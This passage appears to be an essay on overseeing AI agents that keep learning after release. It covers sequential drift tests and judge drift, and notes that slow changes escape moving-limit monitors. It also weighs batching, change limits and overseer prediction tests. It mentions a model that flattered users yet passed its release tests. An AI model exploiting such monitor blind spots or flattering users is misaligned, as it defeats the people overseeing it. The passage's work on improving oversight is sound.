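A cumulative-sum test will still raise a false alarm eventually. Some newer methods limit the chance of ever raising one, however long the monitoring continues. They work like a gambler's account that starts with $1. Each result settles a bet that the system has got worse, at odds that make no profit on average if it hasn't. If it hasn't, the chance that the account ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, so a company can check the account after every case and raise an alarm at $20. This extra protection can delay detection. Farran tested a monitor of this type that detected about as many changes as the strongest competing methods, but took much longer when the change was local.

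*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2025) presents a related test for models that keep adjusting themselves after release. The test compares the average error of all the versions so far with the original version's error. It can estimate errors without correct answers by using the model's own uncertainty, provided that uncertainty still separates right answers from wrong ones well enough. But a long good record can hide a recent decline. If an agent failed on 2% of cases for a year and then on 6%, its average would take another year to reach 4%.

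Learning also makes it hard to decide what counts as normal for a system. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that exchanged answers and stored what they heard. When the monitor's limits were fixed from an early period, ordinary learning set off repeated alarms. Limits that moved with the latest 200 steps mostly prevented these alarms. The researchers then made one agent start giving a stock phrase instead of answers. The moving limits caught the change when it happened over 10 steps but largely missed it when it happened over 800, even though the slower change did more lasting damage to the other agents' accuracy.

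Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. However, their monitor measured how much the answers changed, not whether they were right. A company that compares its agent's failures with those of a reference version can let the agent improve without setting off alarms, as long as someone can tell a failure from a success.

At 6,800 cases a week, that somebody would probably be another language model, which can change too. To detect such changes, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, has people score a fixed set of answers once and the automated judge score the same answers repeatedly. The answers never change, so if the judge's scores move away from the human ones, the judge has changed. When Li replaced one judge with another model, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test at the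 5% level after every new score, raised false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

Li also found that a monitor pooling all topics never detected a mild decline in only one topic, while separate monitors for each topic could detect it.

Human reviewers can also distort the record. After a stricter reviewer joined micro1 in May, the raw scores looked flat over the whole period, but Zhang and Esposito found a clear improvement once they adjusted for who had done the scoring. They recommend having two reviewers score part of every batch and asking reviewers for an overall impression. On a channel for testing changes before release, the average impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 while scores on a technical checklist barely moved. Similarly, OpenAI's testers felt something was off in a model that had passed its tests.

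### Four ways to stop the overseer falling behind

The overseer still has to learn the changes even if they are detected faster, and people revise their beliefs about a system slowly. The company could release fewer versions, limit how much each version changes, delay each one until she understands it, or have her supervise something that changes less. None of the experiments described so far compares these options, so the case for each rests largely on argument.

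**Batching updates.** The company could keep training the agent all week but release only one new version, so the overseer would have a single version to learn. One comparison of 3,800 cases per version would cover the whole week's changes, and the company could run it before any user was affected. If a single update made the new version worse, the company could find that update in at most six tests by testing the version from halfway through the week and repeatedly halving the remaining updates.

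Users might lose little by waiting for batched updates. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that save what they learn between tasks, found that frequent changes to an agent's stored knowledge were not in themselves a sign of useful learning. That evidence is preliminary because each agent had only 30 test tasks per condition. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* argues instead that leaving people to decide when an agent updates wastes performance indefinitely. Batching also conflicts with Cursor's training method, which needs users' reactions to the newest version. A company could give the fast-changing versions to volunteers and the weekly one to everyone else, but the agent would then learn only from the volunteers.

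A company could instead limit how much the system changes, for example by requiring every version to keep 98% of the reference version's correct answers. This is most appealing when an agent has thousands of overseers with little time to study it, because what they have learned stays mostly true. The limit has to cover the total change since the reference version, or 34 small losses could still add up. *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (2026) proposes a limit that adjusts to the danger, where a change to how the drones learn is acceptable only if it is smaller than the narrowest remaining safety margin.

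A strict limit may stop useful learning. Ma and Wu simulated a robot that learned a series of pushing tasks. Its final success rate was 60% when it could adopt only updates that passed their paired test, with 2,000 trials available for each decision. Without that test, a robot that kept practising old examples reached 100% and forgot nothing. A robot that never updated scored 31%, and so did one whose updates had to pass the rule that ignored agreement, because none passed. The simulation was deliberately simple, so the losses could be larger or smaller in practice. A 98% limit also doesn't protect everyone, as the example of the doctor's elderly patients showed.

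**Waiting for the overseer.** Before a release, the overseer could look at 20 cases and predict whether the new version will get each one right. If the new version gets half of them right, someone guessing at random has about a 2% chance of predicting at least 15 correctly, while someone who can predict 80% of such cases has an 80% chance. Unlike the other options, this checks the overseer's mental model directly.

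The questions would have to focus on what has changed. If the new version differed from the old one on only three of the 20 cases, an overseer who knew the old version perfectly and had learned nothing since would score 17 and pass. Someone has to find the differences before writing the questions. Even then, an overseer who passed could still be surprised by a difference that nobody had found.

The main objection is that the company could then release new versions only as fast as she could learn them. An hour of study for each of 34 versions would take up most of her working week, and an urgent repair might have to wait until she had time. The company would need to exempt rollbacks and urgent repairs, and might be tempted to call many other updates urgent. The test is much more practical if the company batches its updates into one release a week.

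**Supervising fixed limits.** People could also supervise limits that stay the same and leave software to monitor the changing policy. For example, a coding agent might have no permission to delete customers' data, and the company might automatically return to the reference version whenever a cumulative-sum test raised an alarm. An overseer could understand these limits without studying any of the 34 updates. The limits would also work at night and between reviews, so a company probably couldn't run such a fast-changing agent safely without them.

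But people can set limits only on harms they have thought of. OpenAI, for example, had no release test for flattery in April 2025. Similarly, an agent could obey every rule about data and permissions while giving worse advice. An overseer who watched only the limits would also get out of practice at judging the agent's work, a skill she would need after an alarm.

For medical software, Feng and colleagues propose that an automatic rule approve routine changes while experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years. An agent that changed every five hours would go through about 3,500 versions in two years, so experts would have to review it far more often.
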